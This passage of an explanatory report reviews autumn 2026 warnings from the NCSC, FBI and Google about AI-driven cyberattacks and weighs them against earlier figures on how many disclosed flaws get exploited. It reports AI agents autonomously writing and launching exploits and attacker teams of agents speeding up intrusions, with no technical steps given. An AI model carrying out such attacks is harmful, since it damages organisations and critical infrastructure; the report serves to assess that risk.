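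Official warnings became more urgent in the autumn. On 3 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the centre's head, Richard Horne, blamed old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long rather than new ways of attacking. At that point, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws vendors were fixing.

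Two weeks later, Google described attacks in which AI carried out more of the attack itself. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one system had exploited flaws without human input, though patches already existed. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. Attackers are therefore using AI in real intrusions that resemble the long attacks AISI tested in simulated networks.

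On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many attackers combined software that security professionals had designed for testing their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the centre, the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, and their tools gave them no new capability but changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks.

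On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The NCSC had also strengthened its language by then, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

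These events don't overturn the summer figures, partly because VulnCheck, Securin and Google counted *flaws* that attackers had used at least once, while the official warnings concern *attacks*. If criminals use an old flaw against ten companies in June and 10,000 in November, a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities still has one entry for it. Attacks could therefore multiply while the share of flaws that are exploited stayed at 1 per cent or fell.

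The summer figures are also too early to rule out a change. VulnCheck's data end in June and Google's in August, but the rise the NCSC described began in September. Mosk's catalogues run to late October, but the count of exploited flaws covers only those published by May. The 1.3 per cent rate does not prove that AI discovery is harmless, because it comes from a period before attackers had widely adopted AI agents.

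The official accounts are also imperfect evidence. The NCSC relies partly on reports from organisations, which may be more likely to suspect AI after months of publicity. It can also be hard to tell from the outside whether a person or an agent carried out an attack. Still, the British, American and Google accounts support the same conclusion, and Google saw at least one system working without human input.

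The NCSC's finding about familiar weaknesses supports the conservative view more directly than the exploitation rates do, because it concerns what attackers use, not what defenders find. It is less reassuring about the volume of attacks. Mosk attributed the steady number of exploited flaws to attackers' limited capacity, and the autumn reports describe cheap agents that add to that capacity. If the limit is easing, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication should rise well above VulnCheck's figure of about 200 per half-year, even if attackers use only known types of weakness.
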